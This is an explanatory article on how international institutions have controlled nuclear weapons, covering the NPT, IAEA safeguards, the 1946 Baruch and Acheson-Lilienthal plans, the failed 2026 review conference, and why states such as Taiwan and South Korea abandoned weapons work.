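# How well international institutions have controlled dangerous technologies, and when their methods transfer to new ones

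## The institutions, the materials and what counts as success

Governments use a system of treaties, inspections and sanctions to control nuclear weapons and try to prevent proliferation, the spread of a weapon or dangerous capability to actors that did not have it. The central treaty is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. More than 190 states have joined it. Nuclear technology is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and harmful or military uses, and governments cannot ban it outright without giving up the electricity it generates. Other dual-use technologies, such as gene synthesis and advanced artificial intelligence, raise the same difficulty, and people who want international control of them often take the nuclear system as their model. Its value as a model depends on how much it achieved, and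 on how much of that achievement came from physical facts about nuclear weapons that may not hold for other technologies.

### Why a bomb needs industrial plant

A nuclear weapon requires fissile material, which here means highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. When a neutron splits a nucleus in either material, the nucleus releases more neutrons, which split other nuclei quickly enough to cause an explosion. Neither material occurs naturally in usable form.

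Uranium from a mine contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the variety (isotope) that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by mass, which differs by only about one per cent. A gas centrifuge, the usual machine for this, raises the share of uranium-235 only slightly on each pass, so plants link hundreds or thousands of them in series and in parallel.

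Enriching uranium to the level of ordinary reactor fuel takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade. Mined uranium has roughly 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. At 4.5 per cent enrichment, the level of the fuel in Iran's Bushehr power station according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026), about 21 of those 140 remain. At 60 per cent, the level of Iran's most enriched stock, less than one remains, and at the 90 per cent of weapons grade, about a tenth of one.

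The quantities of material are small. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as its benchmark for one weapon. It estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent before Israel and the United States bombed its facilities in June 2025. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports that this would be enough for ten weapons if enriched further. At 60 per cent, the stockpile would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, slightly more than ten times the IAEA's benchmark.

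Plutonium, by contrast, forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and it comes out mixed into dangerously radioactive spent fuel. Because plutonium and uranium are different elements, chemical processing can separate them, but the work requires a reprocessing plant with heavy shielding and remote handling. A state that wants plutonium therefore needs both a reactor and such a plant.

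Both routes involve large, specialised facilities and a material that inspectors can weigh. Fissile material is a chokepoint, an input so scarce, hard to replace and traceable that whoever controls it controls the technology. The first proposal for UN control, the Baruch Plan of 1946, would have put the dangerous plants under an international authority. The system governments eventually built leaves the plants under national control, and inspectors check what happens to the material.

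### Rules, inspectors and enforcement

Three bodies of rules and officials share the work: the NPT sets the obligations, the IAEA inspects, and the UN Security Council may enforce.

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China qualify. Any other state can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, so India, which first tested a device in 1974, would have to give up its weapons to join.

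The bargain between the two classes has three parts. First, non-nuclear-weapon states agree not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA inspection of all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities, while the five agree not to transfer weapons to anyone or help others get them. Second, every party keeps an "inalienable right" to civilian nuclear energy, and those with the technology agree to share it. Third, all parties, including the five, agree to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

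Some of these promises can be checked much more precisely than others. The disarmament article sets no deadline or numerical target and provides for no inspections. According to SIPRI's *World nuclear forces* (2026), an annual survey from a Stockholm research institute, nine states held about 12,187 nuclear weapons at the start of 2026, and all nine had strengthened their arsenals during the previous year. The world total is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads they had already retired. Disputes over disarmament have dominated most of the treaty's five-yearly review conferences. The eleventh, in 2026, was the third in a row to close without an agreed document, as the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* records. The NPT looks much less successful when judged on disarmament than on proliferation.

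Article X also lets a state withdraw if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests, on three months' notice to the other parties and to the Security Council. North Korea is the only state to have withdrawn, in 2003, and it tested a weapon three years later. In November 2026 Iran's Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that appoints the Supreme Leader, asked the authorities to study a withdrawal, but Iran remained a member for the time being, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran* (2026).

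The IAEA, founded in 1957, is older than the treaty and has two jobs, to promote civilian nuclear technology and to inspect it. Its safeguards are the accounting, surveillance and inspection of nuclear material to detect diversion to weapons. They give other governments a conclusion about whether a state's material is where the state declared it to be, but sometimes the agency cannot reach one. Its inspectors have had no access to Iran's bombed enrichment sites since June 2025. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* quotes a report in which the agency says it "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material. The agency has not found that Iran diverted any.

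The agency cannot punish anyone. Its 35-nation Board of Governors can find a state in non-compliance and report it to the Security Council, where a binding decision takes nine votes and no veto from a permanent member (ABP Live, *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council*, 2026). The permanent members are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States (Global Issues, *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran*, 2026). These are also the five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers, and each can use its veto to block enforcement against itself or a partner.

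Iran has been through this procedure twice, with different results. The legal process was the same, but the Security Council's permanent members agreed in 2006 and disagreed in 2026. The board first found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Council in February 2006. The Council demanded in July that Iran suspend enrichment, imposed sanctions in December and widened them in 2007, 2008 and 2010, according to *IAEA Referral to UNSC Revives a Two-Decade Dispute as War Complicates Diplomacy*, by the Iranian-American advocacy group NIAC. The board made its second finding in June 2025. It put off the report three times before approving it on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia and China voted against. Eight days later they vetoed an American draft to extend UN monitoring of sanctions on Iran, although it had 11 votes in favour, according to *Russia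 and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (Massoud, 2026).

All of these obligations fall on governments. The NPT's duties rest on "each State Party", so a smuggler or an engineer who sells centrifuge designs does not breach the treaty personally and can be punished only under national law. Potter, who has attended every NPT review conference since 1995, reviews the research in *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint* (2010). He judges the treaty poorly suited to non-state actors because its negotiators gave them little thought. The Security Council tried to fill the gap with Resolution 1540, but that too works through governments, by obliging every state to protect sensitive materials and control exports under its own laws. The gap is tolerable as long as private persons cannot run an enrichment plant. If they could make or copy a technology at home, controlling it would depend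 mostly on the quality of national policing.

### Compliance and effectiveness

Compliance is behaviour that matches a treaty's rules, whether or not the treaty caused it. The NPT has done very well by that measure. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists five of the treaty's more than 190 members as having covertly pursued weapons: Libya, Iran, Syria, North Korea and Iraq.

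A treaty's effectiveness is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. A state with no enemies, no reactors and no interest in the bomb complies from the day it signs, but the treaty hasn't changed its conduct. If such states are the ones that join, a high compliance rate reflects who signed, a distortion known as a selection effect. A treaty can also have a large effect on a member that fails to comply, for example if having to hide its plant from inspectors delays the member's weapons program by ten years.

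Written out, the effect of the treaty on the number of nuclear-armed states at a given date is

E = N₀ − N₁

where N₁ is the number that exist and N₀ the number that would have existed had there been no treaty. Anyone can count N₁. Nobody can observe N₀, because history ran only once, and this is the counterfactual problem. CSIS adds that deterrence makes it worse: a government that considers a secret programme, expects inspectors to find it and drops the idea may leave no trace at all. A head count also misses delay. If the treaty postpones a bomb by fifteen years and the count comes in the sixteenth, E is zero.

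### Kennedy's forecast and the nine

Writers on the subject often use an old forecast for N₀, usually one by President John F. Kennedy. On 21 March 1963 a reporter asked him whether he still hoped for a ban on nuclear tests. Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, replied that he was "haunted by the feeling" that by 1970, "unless we are successful", there might be 10 nuclear powers instead of 4, and by 1975 there might be 15 or 20. He then spoke of a possible world in the 1970s with "15 or 20 or 25" of them. Sixty-three years later there are nine: the five that the NPT recognises, and India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Subtracting nine from 25 makes it appear that the treaty kept 16 states from becoming nuclear powers.

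The subtraction fails for several reasons, beginning with what Kennedy said. He was warning of what would happen if the test-ban talks failed, and the NPT did not yet exist. He was also defending those talks against critics in Congress, which gave him a reason to choose a frightening number. Part of his condition was then met within months, when a 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

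The timing also weakens the case that the NPT was the main restraint. By the end of 1975 six states had exploded a nuclear device, far short of the 15 or 20 forecast, but the treaty had been in force for only five years, and France and China were still outside it. Most of the gap between forecast and outcome had therefore opened before the treaty had much time to take effect. Jacques Hymans, a political scientist whose work Potter reviews, similarly argues that if the treaty were the main restraint, one would expect far more proliferation before most states joined.

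Forecasters of the period tended to overestimate proliferation in any case. An American intelligence estimate of 1957 listed ten leading candidates for the bomb, among them Canada, Japan and Sweden, and expected Sweden to have its first weapons in about 1961. None of those three has ever built one, and Sweden's forecast date passed seven years before the NPT opened for signature. By contrast, Potter's own project, which studied 13 countries one at a time shortly before 2010, expected little proliferation over the following decade, and none of the 13 is among today's nine nuclear-armed states.

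The nine states with nuclear weapons today do not include South Africa, which built weapons and dismantled them, or Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which gave up the Soviet weapons left on their soil. Potter cites a count by Harald Müller and Andreas Schmidt of 36 states that have at some time engaged in nuclear weapons activities, a broad category that includes early research. Ten of them, today's nine and South Africa, went on to build a bomb, and it is more useful to ask why the others stopped.

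CSIS reports that no state has produced a nuclear weapon while subject to the NPT and its safeguards, which is stronger evidence for the treaty than Kennedy's forecast. China tested before the treaty existed; India, Pakistan and Israel never joined; and North Korea left before its first test. This could be because membership makes a bomb very hard to build, or because governments determined to have one stay out or leave. Potter reads the research as showing that the treaty does some of both, constraining its members and also screening which states join.

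### The rival explanations

Five explanations for the small number of nuclear-armed states compete. Each implies traces that a researcher could look for.

| Explanation | Claim | Evidence that would set it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty and inspections | Legal commitment and the risk of detection stopped states that would otherwise have gone ahead | Officials who cite the treaty or fear of inspectors in private papers; programmes that inspectors exposed in time; members that show more restraint than similar non-members |
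| Great-power pressure | The United States and the Soviet Union restrained other states with threats, sanctions and promises of protection | Diplomatic archives in which a threat or guarantee comes just before a reversal; weaker restraint where no patron had leverage |
| Technical difficulty | Many states that tried could not make the material | Budgets, failed plants and long delays in the records of programmes |
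| Lack of desire | Most governments never wanted the bomb, or lost interest for domestic reasons | Cabinet papers with no serious proposal; decisions against the bomb that predate the treaty |
| Norms | Governments came to see the bomb as improper for a respectable state | Moral or reputational arguments in private deliberation; restraint by capable, threatened states under little pressure |

Timing is the simplest of these tests, and it needs archives or detailed country histories. A government that abandoned its programme before the NPT opened for signature cannot have done so because it had signed. Public speeches are weaker evidence. Potter heard more than a hundred national statements at the 1995 conference that extended the treaty indefinitely. They were nearly unanimous about the treaty's benefits, and Potter thought many were heartfelt, but a government would have had reason to make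 such a statement whatever had restrained it. Researchers can use statistics to compare many states at once, but only if they can allow for the differences between states that joined early and those that held out. Inspection records show what inspectors caught but contain little about plans that governments dropped for fear of inspectors.

The explanations also overlap, which limits what any single test can show. CSIS argues that inspections matter largely because they show powerful states where to direct sanctions or threats. If so, the treaty and great-power pressure are parts of the same mechanism. Potter's case studies of Japan, South Africa, South Korea, Turkey and Ukraine suggest that the treaty also worked through domestic politics, by strengthening officials who already opposed the bomb in arguments at home. Lawrence Scheinman, whose 1990 essay Potter draws on, found that in virtually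 every case something other than the NPT could explain a state's decision. He still thought the treaty was necessary because it changed the setting in which governments decided.

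## The plan for UN control of atomic energy and the narrower system that followed

The first proposals for international control came from scientists, before anyone had tested a bomb. In July 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged President Franklin D. Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the American bomb project and open talks on joint control of atomic energy, warning that there would otherwise be an arms race. According to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), a study from Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, Bohr left the meeting believing he had made an impression, but Roosevelt thought Bohr might be a security risk.

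Governments took up the idea only after Hiroshima. The United States, Britain and Canada called for a UN commission on atomic energy in November 1945, the Soviet Union agreed in December, and the General Assembly created it on 24 January 1946 without a dissenting vote. The members of the Security Council and Canada each had a seat. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study by the research service of the US Congress, notes that the Soviet Union had insisted on one condition: on security matters, the commission would answer to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

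### Why the American planners rejected inspection

In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under Dean Acheson to prepare the American position. The committee gave most of the work to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, head of a public power agency. Their leading scientist was the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory. They published their conclusions in March as *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

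*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) began from the overlap between peaceful and military work. Generating electricity and building a bomb require the same mines, plants and skills for much of the process. A government that merely promises not to build bombs can therefore acquire most of what it needs to build one, and its neighbours have only its word that it will stop there.

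The consultants first tried to design a system around inspection, but they concluded unanimously that it would fail if it were the only safeguard. Inspectors would have to cover every stage from the mine to the weapon, on every technical route, because no single checkpoint was reliable enough. They would also need to know as much as the people running the plants. An agency that only inspected would fall behind the science, and its staff would not know how to look for a factory that used a process unfamiliar to them.

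The consultants thought the human difficulties were even greater. They cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, the type that then enriched uranium, would need 300 inspectors. The inspectors would have to question staff of every rank and track where scientists, and probably students, worked. Few able people would want such a job, and Americans would resent the intrusion as much as anyone. Every visit would also call the host government's honesty into question, and governments that suspected each other would have a reason to start secret work of their own.

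The plan sought to remove rivalry between countries by transferring their dangerous atomic activities to an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would have "exclusive jurisdiction to conduct all intrinsically dangerous operations". The Authority would own the uranium mines, refine the ore, run the plants that made fissile material and carry out research, including research on explosives. Countries could still run power stations and laboratories under its licence.

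This meant inspectors would not have to prove what a country intended. If only the authority could lawfully mine uranium or run an enrichment plant, any national mine or plant would itself be a violation. The authority's own research would keep its staff up to date and make the work more attractive. The consultants also wanted the authority's plants spread among countries in a "strategic balance", so that if the system collapsed, no government would have most of them on its soil.

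The scheme rested on two technical assumptions, and neither held up well. The first was that atomic energy required uranium, and that uranium had few enough sources to control. Barnard and colleagues acknowledged that the problem would be "vastly more difficult" if clay or iron could yield atomic energy. The second was that the authority could "denature" reactor fuel by adding isotopes that made it unusable in bombs but still usable in power stations. The consultants conceded that a capable country could reverse the process. Other scientists and General Leslie Groves, the wartime head of the bomb project, soon criticised the idea as impractical, and Zaidi and Dafoe consider it misguided in retrospect. Without denaturing, the national power stations that the plan classed as safe would have been much more dangerous.

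The plan also protected the American position during the transition. In its covering letter, Acheson's committee proposed releasing information in stages and estimated that the first disclosures might save a well-equipped rival up to one year of a five-year bomb programme. The United States could keep making bombs after the authority began work and would decide later when to stop.

### Baruch's terms and the Soviet reply

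The financier Bernard Baruch, appointed by President Harry Truman, presented the American plan on 14 June 1946. He kept the international authority but reduced its role, leaving mining and refining to private industry. He also demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and wanted no permanent member of the Security Council to be able to veto the punishment. The United States would begin destroying its bombs only after the plan was in operation, according to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), a history published by the Los Alamos laboratory.

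Baruch's plan was to begin with a survey of Soviet resources. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to proceed. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto, since the United States could have collected the information and then withdrawn with little loss.

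Baruch argued hardest over the formal veto, which probably mattered less. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the only real sanction would be war, which no Security Council vote could prevent or guarantee. Baruch had stressed the veto so much in public that he had little room to compromise.

Andrei Gromyko presented the Soviet counter-proposal five days after Baruch's speech. He called for a ban on atomic weapons and the destruction of all existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each state would punish violations under its own laws. Two UN committees would oversee compliance and the exchange of information, and the Security Council veto would remain.

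The two plans put disarmament and inspection in opposite orders. Gromyko's plan required the United States to give up its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. Baruch's required the Soviet Union to reveal its mines and plants while the United States could still attack them with atomic bombs. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, American officials had lost hope of agreement by the middle of 1946 and were negotiating for propaganda. Historians believe that the Soviet government did not expect its own plan to succeed either.

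In December 1946, ten members of the commission voted for the American plan and none voted against it, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which the others understood as a veto. The Security Council sent the question back to the commission in March 1947, and in May 1948 the commission reported that it had reached a stalemate. The General Assembly kept the talks going until November 1949, three months after the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

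### Why the effort failed

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure had more than enough causes. The archival evidence is stronger for some of these causes than for others.

The evidence that the Soviet Union was determined to build a bomb is strong. Stalin committed himself fully to one after August 1945 and opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. One historian estimates that his programme cost more in absolute terms than the American one, although the war had devastated the country. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. But Gromyko added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up American bombs, which also fits an account in which each refusal reinforced the other. Stalin had committed himself to the bomb months before either version of the plan existed, although Summerscales writes that Soviet officials showed cautious interest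 in the Acheson-Lilienthal version and rejected only Baruch's.

American terms also made agreement harder. Baruch and his team thought their plan was the most the United States could safely offer, and they preferred no deal to a softer one because they expected the American monopoly to last. From November 1945, less than four years before the first Soviet test, Groves usually estimated that a Soviet bomb was twenty years away. Demobilisation also made the bomb more important to American defence and harder to give up. Wu reports that the US Army had discharged nearly seven million people by April 1946. Oppenheimer wrote in 1948 that Soviet non-cooperation was an essential part of why the plan failed, but he also faulted the United States for relying on UN forums instead of approaching Soviet leaders directly.

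Secrecy helped keep Groves's error from being corrected. He believed that the United States and its allies could corner the world's uranium, and in December 1945 he claimed that they controlled 97 per cent of output. He treated the effort as a state secret, so few people could question the forecast he based on it. Two senior science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. Military planners were also poorly informed about the American arsenal. A war plan of January 1946 assumed 196 bombs when there were about seven.

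More openness might not have helped international control, however. Some American generals and commentators wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that reliable intelligence about Soviet progress could have strengthened the case for an attack.

Domestic politics influenced the American offer more than it influenced the Soviet answer. Truman chose Baruch largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him, and Baruch rewrote the plan partly because he refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's work. In February 1946, news of a Soviet spy ring turned American opinion against sharing information. Congress then passed a law that banned sharing information on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared international safeguards effective. Wu suggests that the law may have made other countries doubt American promises to give up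 the monopoly.

The most convincing explanation for the plan's failure is that the Soviet Union was determined to build its own bomb, and that inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have given the United States a list of Soviet targets. Even a more skilful negotiator than Baruch could not easily have solved the inspection problem.

Some AI proposals now revive the 1946 plan. Zaidi and Dafoe draw nine lessons from the episode for people who want to control powerful technologies today, but they warn that it is a single case in which one large shock could have changed the outcome. They therefore advise readers to study how decisions were made and put less weight on the outcome.

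By that standard their lessons vary in strength. The United States did officially propose to hand its most powerful weapon to an international body, and sceptics of cooperation did support the proposal for a time, so both are possible. But a single case cannot show how often such proposals succeed, or whether sceptics' support is generally crucial. The advice to look for allies among officials about to leave office rests on two men, Byrnes and the war secretary Henry Stimson, in the same government within a few months of each other.

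Even the judgement that the failure was overdetermined goes beyond the documents, because it is a claim about what would have happened under other conditions. Zaidi and Dafoe themselves list several conditions that might have produced agreement, such as if Stalin had died in late 1945 or if the two powers had been military equals.

### Inspected national plants

In December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower made a more modest proposal for atomic energy at the United Nations, Atoms for Peace, which left disarmament as a distant goal. The United States had closely guarded its reactor technology because a reactor that generates power can also make plutonium. Eisenhower proposed to share some of this technology with countries that promised not to develop weapons, through a new international agency that would distribute nuclear material for peaceful use.

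The agency became the IAEA, whose statute entered into force in 1957. Summerscales describes it as a weaker version of the authority proposed in 1946. It owned no mines and ran no enrichment plants, and at first it could inspect only projects it had assisted or that governments had placed under its safeguards. The Soviet Union had dismissed Atoms for Peace as propaganda but joined as a founding member. By then prospectors had found far more uranium than the 1946 planners expected, so an international monopoly of the mines would no longer have been practical.

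Atoms for Peace spread nuclear technology as well as safeguards. Summerscales blames it for the weapons programmes of France, India and Pakistan, which he says began with peaceful assistance. France is a doubtful example, since it had founded an atomic energy commission in 1945. The general problem, which the consultants had identified in 1946, is that assistance with reactors also helps a country towards a bomb.

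Meanwhile, Britain tested its first nuclear bomb in 1952, followed by France in 1960 and China in October 1964. The Chinese test alarmed American officials because China was poor and hostile to both superpowers. President Lyndon Johnson set up a committee under the former defence official Roswell Gilpatric, which in January 1965 urged him to make non-proliferation a much higher priority. The test also added urgency to the proposal for a non-proliferation treaty, which Ireland had promoted at the United Nations since the late 1950s and the General Assembly had endorsed unanimously in 1961.

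The superpowers disagreed mainly over West Germany. The United States had been considering a NATO nuclear fleet with crews from several member countries, which the Soviet Union feared would give West Germany access to the bomb. Once the United States dropped the plan, the two governments could work together, and in August 1967 they submitted identical drafts of a treaty to the disarmament conference in Geneva.

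The superpowers could agree in 1967 because they had much less to give up than in 1946. Each kept its weapons, and neither had to admit inspectors to its own plants. That duty fell on countries without the bomb, and both superpowers benefited when those countries stayed without it. Political scientists have since modelled this shared interest as a form of collusion. Washington also pressured particular allies. The superpowers could still control other countries' technology together while they raced each other. Summerscales puts the arsenals produced by the Cold War race at well over 50,000 weapons.

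The countries without nuclear weapons won changes to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The 1967 drafts mentioned disarmament only in the preamble and made the treaty permanent. The final text contained a binding article on disarmament negotiations and required a conference after 25 years to decide whether the treaty should continue. The prospect of that decision gave the non-nuclear states some leverage over the five nuclear powers.

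| Scheme | Who runs the dangerous plants | Existing bombs | Response to violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acheson-Lilienthal report, March 1946 | An international authority | The United States hands them over in the last stage, on no fixed date | An illegal plant warns other governments in time to act |
| Baruch Plan, June 1946 | An international authority, with mining and refining left to private firms | The United States gives them up after controls are working | Certain punishment, with no veto |
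| Gromyko's plan, June 1946 | National governments | Owners destroy them within three months | National courts, and a Security Council with a veto |
| NPT and IAEA | National governments, with inspection in non-nuclear-weapon states | Five states keep theirs and promise to negotiate | The IAEA reports, and the Security Council may act, subject to veto |

The narrower system gave up the rule against national ownership of enrichment plants, which would have made violations easy to recognise. Under the NPT a country may lawfully own such a plant, so inspectors have to establish what it does with the material. If the country leaves the treaty, it keeps the plant. The narrower system also treats states unequally, whereas the 1946 plans, despite their faults, would eventually have applied the same rules to all of them.

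In return for accepting narrower controls, governments got a system they were able to adopt. It closely resembles the scheme that the 1946 consultants had rejected as insecure. The inspection record since then is the best test of whether the consultants were right.

### Permanent treaty, failed reviews

The 1995 conference on the treaty's future extended it indefinitely. Members also adopted a resolution supporting a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, according to The Astana Times' *NPT Nuclear Talks Enter Final Stretch in New York* (2026). Indefinite extension removed the risk that the treaty would lapse, but it also took away the non-nuclear states' strongest bargaining tool, the threat to let it expire. From then on they relied on the five-yearly review conferences to press the nuclear powers. The 2000 conference agreed 13 practical steps towards disarmament and the 2010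 conference a 64-point action plan, but none since has agreed a final document.

The causes have varied. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on the Middle East zone, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant.

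In 2026 the most visible dispute was over Iran. A paragraph in the final draft stated that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats anonymously told the Arms Control Association that the American delegation insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it and also objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. On 22 May the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced that there was no consensus and declined to put the text to the members. He called the Iran paragraph "a very important reason" but said other sections had difficulties too.

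The negotiators had already made substantial cuts in search of agreement. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that the last draft no longer mentioned Iran's non-compliance or expressed concern about North Korea's programme. It also no longer directly called for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START, the treaty limiting their arsenals, which had expired in February.

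Observers disagree about whether the problem goes beyond regional disputes. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, sees a conference deadlocked over one regional issue in 2015, 2022 and 2026, and argues that review conferences should not focus on such issues. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that Russia alone blocked the 2022 document, whereas several countries were ready to obstruct the 2026 one, and the five recognised nuclear powers resisted serious discussion of disarmament. Viet's account and the cuts to the draft fit the Chatham House view better. Removing the Iran paragraph might have produced a document, but one with little about the arsenals.

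The failure to agree on a final document had very little legal effect. The NPT remains in force indefinitely, its members have the same obligations as before, and the IAEA's inspection agreements continue. A final document records political commitments and an agreed view of how the treaty is working. It cannot amend the treaty, which has a separate and much harder amendment procedure. The treaty also stayed in force after the conferences of 1980, 1990 and 2005 ended without agreed final declarations.

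The political damage is harder to measure, and nobody has yet shown that a failed conference led any government to seek a bomb. Viet called a third failure in a row "disastrous for this regime", while Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment, one of five experts in *What Did the NPT Review Conference Achieve?* (Panda, Reif and colleagues, 2026), described the treaty as "not broken, but bent". Panda was somewhat reassured that members still regard it as essential 16 years after their last consensus document. Without new documents, members have no agreed way to update their commitments as arsenals grow, and non-nuclear states have less to show for their restraint.

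### Motives and missed options in the archives

Historians can reconstruct American motives in the 1940s unusually well because officials wrote down their arguments and the government later released many of the papers. The documents show that some officials sincerely supported control, while others supported it mainly so that they could blame the Soviet Union when talks failed. Soviet motives are less certain because Zaidi and Dafoe had much less historical work to draw on. The record of recent conferences is even thinner and depends on press statements and anonymous diplomats.

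Archives also preserve options that governments considered and dropped. In December 1945 the State Department had a plan that let one stage of control begin before the previous one was complete, which might have eased the dispute over who should go first. Byrnes left key passages about the stages out of the proposal he took to Moscow, but had to restore them because Truman was displeased. Six months later Baruch presented a sequence that began with a survey of Soviet resources.

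We cannot tell from the papers whether the looser plan would have worked, because Stalin never had to respond to a detailed offer on those terms. Historians who think he would have refused infer this from his commitment to the bomb and his hostility to inspectors. The inference is reasonable, but it rests on how he behaved when the United States had the bomb and he did not.

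## Country histories: who sought the bomb, who stopped and why

To apply the test of timing, a historian has to find when a government decided to stop and what changed just before. A threat from an ally suggests that the government stopped under pressure, while an earlier loss of interest among ministers suggests that it stopped by preference. Later events also help, because a government that resumes the work whenever outside scrutiny eases has not changed its mind about wanting the bomb.

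The five governments below all worked towards a bomb, or towards the means of making one, and all stopped.

| Country | Joined the NPT | Stopped | What changed just before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 1970 | In stages, 1976 to 1988 | American demands, renewed after each discovery |
| South Korea | 1975 | By about 1978 | An American threat to break the alliance |
| Sweden | 1970, after signing in 1968 | During the 1960s | No single event; rising cost and a divided governing party |
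| South Africa | 1991 | 1989 to 1990 | A new president, and peace agreements on its borders |
| Libya | 1975 | December 2003 | Secret talks with Britain and the United States, and the seizure of a shipment |

Sweden and South Africa ended their nuclear weapons programs before they joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan, South Korea and Libya kept working on weapons after they joined. Joining did not end the work in any of the five countries, so any effect the treaty had on them must have come about in some other way.

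### Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan had a strong motive to seek nuclear weapons. China had tested a bomb in 1964, and after President Richard Nixon visited Beijing in 1972, Taiwan's leaders had reason to doubt how long American protection would last.

In 1967 Taiwan's defence ministry proposed making plutonium for weapons. The physicist Wu Ta-you advised President Chiang Kai-shek against it, and Chiang dropped that plan, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed* (1997). Some in the military later called Wu a traitor. But the work continued less directly. In 1969 Taiwan began work on uranium fuel, a reprocessing facility and a plutonium laboratory, according to the Taipei Times (1999), which cites research by David Albright and Corey Gay. Between 1972 and 1974 Taiwan bought about 100 tonnes of South African uranium.

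*U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr 2007) traces the American response through declassified papers. In November 1972 US intelligence analysts concluded that Taiwan intended to develop the ability to make and test a bomb. They calculated that its research reactor, bought from Canada, could produce enough plutonium for two weapons a year. But they doubted that Taiwan would build any, because it depended on the United States for its security.

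Over the next few years American officials repeatedly found suspect work, and each time Taiwan promised to stop. In 1973 they learned that Taiwan had approached Belgian and French companies about a reprocessing plant, and Taiwan's foreign minister assured them that the government had dropped the idea. In 1976 they had what they called "conclusive evidence" of a secret effort to acquire reprocessing technology, and Taiwan promised in writing to give up reprocessing. In April 1977 Premier Chiang Ching-kuo accepted further American demands, which according to the Carnegie Endowment (2007) included shutting down the reactor. A year later an American team found signs of secret uranium enrichment. Chiang renounced nuclear weapons again, but complained that Washington treated Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate".

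The reactor was running again in the 1980s. In January 1988 Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute and apparently a CIA source, disappeared with his family. American officials then found a hot cell at the institute, a shielded room where technicians can extract plutonium from spent fuel. Taiwan had not yet extracted any there, but the United States made it dismantle the hot cell and close the reactor permanently.

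The repeated warnings are the clearest evidence for great-power pressure in any of the five histories, because a government that had lost interest would not have needed so many. Burr adds that American officials suspected some scientists and officers of wanting to continue the work despite their leaders' promises, so Washington kept monitoring the institute after each promise.

IAEA inspectors supplied some of the evidence behind the US pressure on Taiwan. The agency's head of safeguards inspected the reactor and related facilities in 1976, and what he found raised concern about secret reprocessing. The Institute for Science and International Security credits the IAEA with a vital role in the 1970s, when it installed extra cameras, examined irradiated fuel and checked Taiwan's declarations. In 1988 the decisive information seems to have come from the CIA's source. Washington could make Taiwan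 close a reactor only because Taiwan needed American protection. Burr notes that the United States had no such power over India or Pakistan.

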